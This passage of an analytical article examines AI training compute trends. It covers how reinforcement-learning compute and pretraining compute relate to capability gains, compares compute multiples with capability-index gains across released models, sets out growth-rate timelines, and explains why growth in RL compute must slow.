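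The predictions also extend only a fairly short way beyond the fitted data. In their main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the score at 100,000. For the larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the score at 45,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a simpler one in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data very well and gave reliable predictions in mathematics up to twice the compute, with larger errors in coding and planning. The two curves differ most for large increases in compute, which are the increases a forecaster would need to predict.

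### Why RL and pretraining compute don't add up to a predictor

The rough estimate that reasoning training replaced about nine tenths of pretraining compute comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Using limited data, the paper estimates that GPT-4o would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on three tests of mathematics and science. o1 also reasons for much longer than GPT-4o before answering, so the factor of ten includes the benefit of that extra compute.

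In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of post-training with the new methods replaced $180 million of pretraining, or $90 of pretraining for each dollar of post-training. Ord's figures give a very different rate for a model like Grok 4. If ten times the pretraining gives the same gain as 1,000 times the RL, and a developer has already used equal amounts of both, then 999 more units of RL are worth nine more units of pretraining, which makes each unit of RL worth less than a hundredth of a unit of pretraining.

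Both rates are rough, but they differ by a factor of about 10,000, so no plausible correction would make them equal. They can both be right, because the first applies to introducing RL to models that had hardly any, and the second to adding more to a model that already has a lot. Forecasters therefore can't predict capability just by adding RL compute to pretraining compute. They need the two amounts separately, along with the RL method and how long the model thinks when answering.

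Results for released models bear this out. The table sets the compute multiples estimated earlier against the gain in ECI.

| Models compared | Change in training compute | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | About 10 times the total | 11.4 |
| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 10 times the pretraining | 8.3 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 10 times the RL, up to about 2 times the total | 7.8 |
| o1 to o3 | 10 times the RL, probably less than 2 times the total | 4.4 |
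| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | About 5% more chip-hours | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro | 3 times the pretraining | 16.1 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | About a quarter of the total | 12.4 |

Of the two largest gains, one came when pretraining compute tripled and the other when total compute fell sharply. Better methods and data must account for much of both gains. These comparisons can't show how much each cause contributed, because the developers changed many things between releases.

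### How long ten times takes

A tenfold increase is only news if it happened faster than usual. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, ten times takes about 17 months:

12 × log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 17.2

Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four to six times a year for growth in training compute, so a tenfold increase would take between 15 and 20 months. Other measures of compute grow at different rates.

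| What is growing | Growth | Time to reach ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5 times a year | 17 months |
| Training compute of notable AI models of all kinds, since 2010 | 4.4 times a year | 19 months |
| OpenAI's computing capacity, 2023 to 2025 | About 4 times a year | 20 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times a year | 30 months |
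| RL compute of reasoning models, around 2025 | 10 times every 3 to 5 months | 3 to 5 months |

The figure for notable models comes from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the RL figure comes from The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, which reports an Epoch AI analysis.

Several claims look different when compared with the trend over the same period. xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024 and Grok 3 six months later. The trend would have given a little over twice the compute in that time, so a tenfold increase in pretraining was far above it. GPT-4.5 came 23 months after GPT-4. The trend would have given about 23 times the compute, so OpenAI's roughly tenfold increase was well below it. DeepSeek tripled its pretraining compute in the 16 months from V3 to V4-Pro, when the trend would have given more than eight times as much.

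The right baseline for a claim about RL compute is the growth of RL compute. o3 followed o1 by four months and Grok 4 followed Grok 3 by five, and RL compute was growing fast enough then that a tenfold increase over either interval was ordinary. For o3 the comparison is partly circular, because Epoch AI's estimate of RL growth draws on the jump from o1 to o3. A company can also beat the trend just by catching up, since the trend describes the largest models and a smaller company starts from a lower base.

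### Which models the trend line follows

Epoch AI's trend follows the models with the most training compute, which are often not the most capable. Counting only pretraining compute, or only the most capable models, gives a different forecast. Each line in the next table starts at GPT-4 (March 2023, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) and ends at either Grok 4, the largest known run, or GPT-5, which ranked first on the ECI when OpenAI released it in August 2025.

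| What the line follows | Compute at the end (FLOP) | Growth per year | Multiple after two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, total training | 5 × 10^26 | 3.9 | 15 |
| Largest run, pretraining only | 2.5–3.3 × 10^26 | 2.9–3.3 | 8–11 |
| Best model, total training | 3.3–6.0 × 10^25 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Best model, pretraining only | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Two points don't make a reliable trend, and the estimates for both later models are uncertain, but the rows differ by far more than those errors are likely to explain. The largest runs are the right basis for forecasting how many chips or how much electricity the next large run will need. A trend based on them would badly overstate the compute behind the models most people use.

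It can also lead to a wrong forecast of capability. The best ECI score rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That is about 17 points for every tenfold increase in the compute of the largest run, but between 50 and 120 points for every tenfold increase in the compute of the best model. It is hard to believe that compute alone had the larger effect.

A model's capability depends on how efficiently its training uses compute, as well as on how much compute it uses. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. It estimates that the compute needed for a given level falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, seven months of progress would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. The estimate weights the capability levels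 by judgement, and progress at the frontier may well be slower because followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs. Even at a much lower rate, a compute multiple would be a weak guide to capability unless the forecaster also knew how much the methods had improved.

### Why growth in RL has to slow

RL compute could grow tenfold every four months only while it was a small part of the total. Suppose a developer's RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute, pretraining stays the same, and the developer can afford to increase total training compute fivefold a year. RL reaches 10% of pretraining after four months and 100% after eight. After about ten months, total compute reaches the most the developer can afford. From then on, RL can grow only slightly faster than the total, so its next tenfold increase takes well over a year.

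This has probably happened already at the largest companies. According to The Decoder, reasoning training typically took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP when Epoch AI made its analysis. Growing tenfold every four months, it would have reached Grok 4's total of 5 × 10^26 within 11 to 15 months. A forecast that extended 2025's RL growth through 2026 would therefore have been far too high.

Capability has not slowed in the same way so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best ECI score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, and linked the change to reasoning models and RL. The best score rose another 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Either RL was still growing quickly, or larger pretraining runs, better methods and longer reasoning made up for its slowdown. Outsiders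 can't tell which without compute figures for the newer models.

Growth in total training compute will also face a limit. If training compute grows fivefold a year while the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new chips must double each year, unless the run lasts longer or uses the chips better. For now, the leading companies can take a growing share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

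### What is missing for 2026

The fivefold trend rests mostly on older models. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that data on closed frontier models were limited after early 2025. In July, the largest run it knew of was still Grok 4, then a year old. Growth of fivefold a year from Grok 4 would put the largest run at about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for three or four months, training could plausibly have used anywhere from less than 6 × 10^26 to about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The top of that range is close to the trend, and the bottom is about the size of Grok 4.

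In late 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Total training compute would have passed that level around the end of 2025 if it had followed the fivefold trend. Both the forecast and the trend could be right if developers put most of the increase into RL. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI hasn't published Astra's total compute or how it divided that compute between pretraining and RL.
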